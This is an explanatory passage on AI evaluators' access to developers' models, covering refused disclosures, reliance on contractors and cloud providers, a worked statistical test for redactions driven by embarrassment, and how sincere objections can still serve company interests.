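The summer monitoring pilot provides the clearest evidence of a refusal. OpenAI would not let the evaluators disclose redactions, although it allowed this in the Hugging Face report. No white-box test of a closed model was known by January 2026, which may reflect other refusals.

Google's enclave test and OpenAI's decision in November to share source code and unfinished models are evidence against the claim that developers generally object in bad faith. It is also unfair to accuse a company of refusing a safer method that no evaluator proposed. Outsiders rarely know what evaluators proposed or how the company replied, because negotiations over access are mostly private. Evaluators could improve the record by publishing their requests, as METR did with its list of questions before the Hugging Face investigation.

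#### Trusting contractors and partners

Developers often trust outsiders who help with the business. Anthropic gave contractors access to restricted models, and thousands of people at partner companies could probably use Mythos. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues noted that even large AI developers mostly relied on cloud companies for some or all of their computing. Many developers must therefore have kept model weights on another company's machines.

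These arrangements weaken the theft objection, but they do less to address concerns about trade secrets and publication. A cloud company can run a machine without reading what is on it and has no reason to write about how its customer trains models, but an evaluator has to understand the material and report what it finds to others.

#### Removing what embarrasses

The Hugging Face report contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI removed most quotations of the agents' reasoning from the public version, but that version still gave an unflattering account of the attack. Google's public silence about its own breaches looks worse because it protected neither a trade secret nor the public.

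Someone who has seen the full version of a report could test for this sign statistically. Suppose an auditor finds 40 passages that are about equally secret, half of them unfavourable to the company and half neutral. The company removes 14 of the unfavourable passages and 6 of the neutral ones. If it had chosen those 20 passages without regard to how they made it look, the chance of removing at least 14 unfavourable ones would have been about 1.3 percent. The auditor would have good reason to suspect that embarrassment had influenced the choice.

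The calculation is reliable only if the auditor is right that the passages were equally secret. An unfavourable passage often describes a weakness in a safeguard, so the company may have a better reason to hide it than to hide a neutral passage. The result would be more convincing if a second reader rated the passages for secrecy without knowing which ones the company had removed. From 2028, auditors will be able to compare full and redacted documents under the Illinois law, so a test like this may become practical.

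#### Sincere and convenient at once

An objection can be sincere and still serve the company. An engineer may support a strict contract because she fears that a training method will reach a rival, while a lawyer at the same company supports it for fear of lawsuits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* notes that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations and may soon sell shares to the public. A damaging report or a leaked secret before such a sale would cost the owners a great deal of money.

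It is more useful for an evaluator to ask which restriction would prevent a leak, and to offer a check that respects it, than to accuse the company of bad faith. The accusation will probably not help, because some of the people the evaluator is negotiating with really are worried about leaks. If the company accepts the offer, the evaluator gets most of what it needs. If the company refuses and cannot name a remaining danger, outsiders have a much better reason to doubt the objection than the company's financial interest alone.
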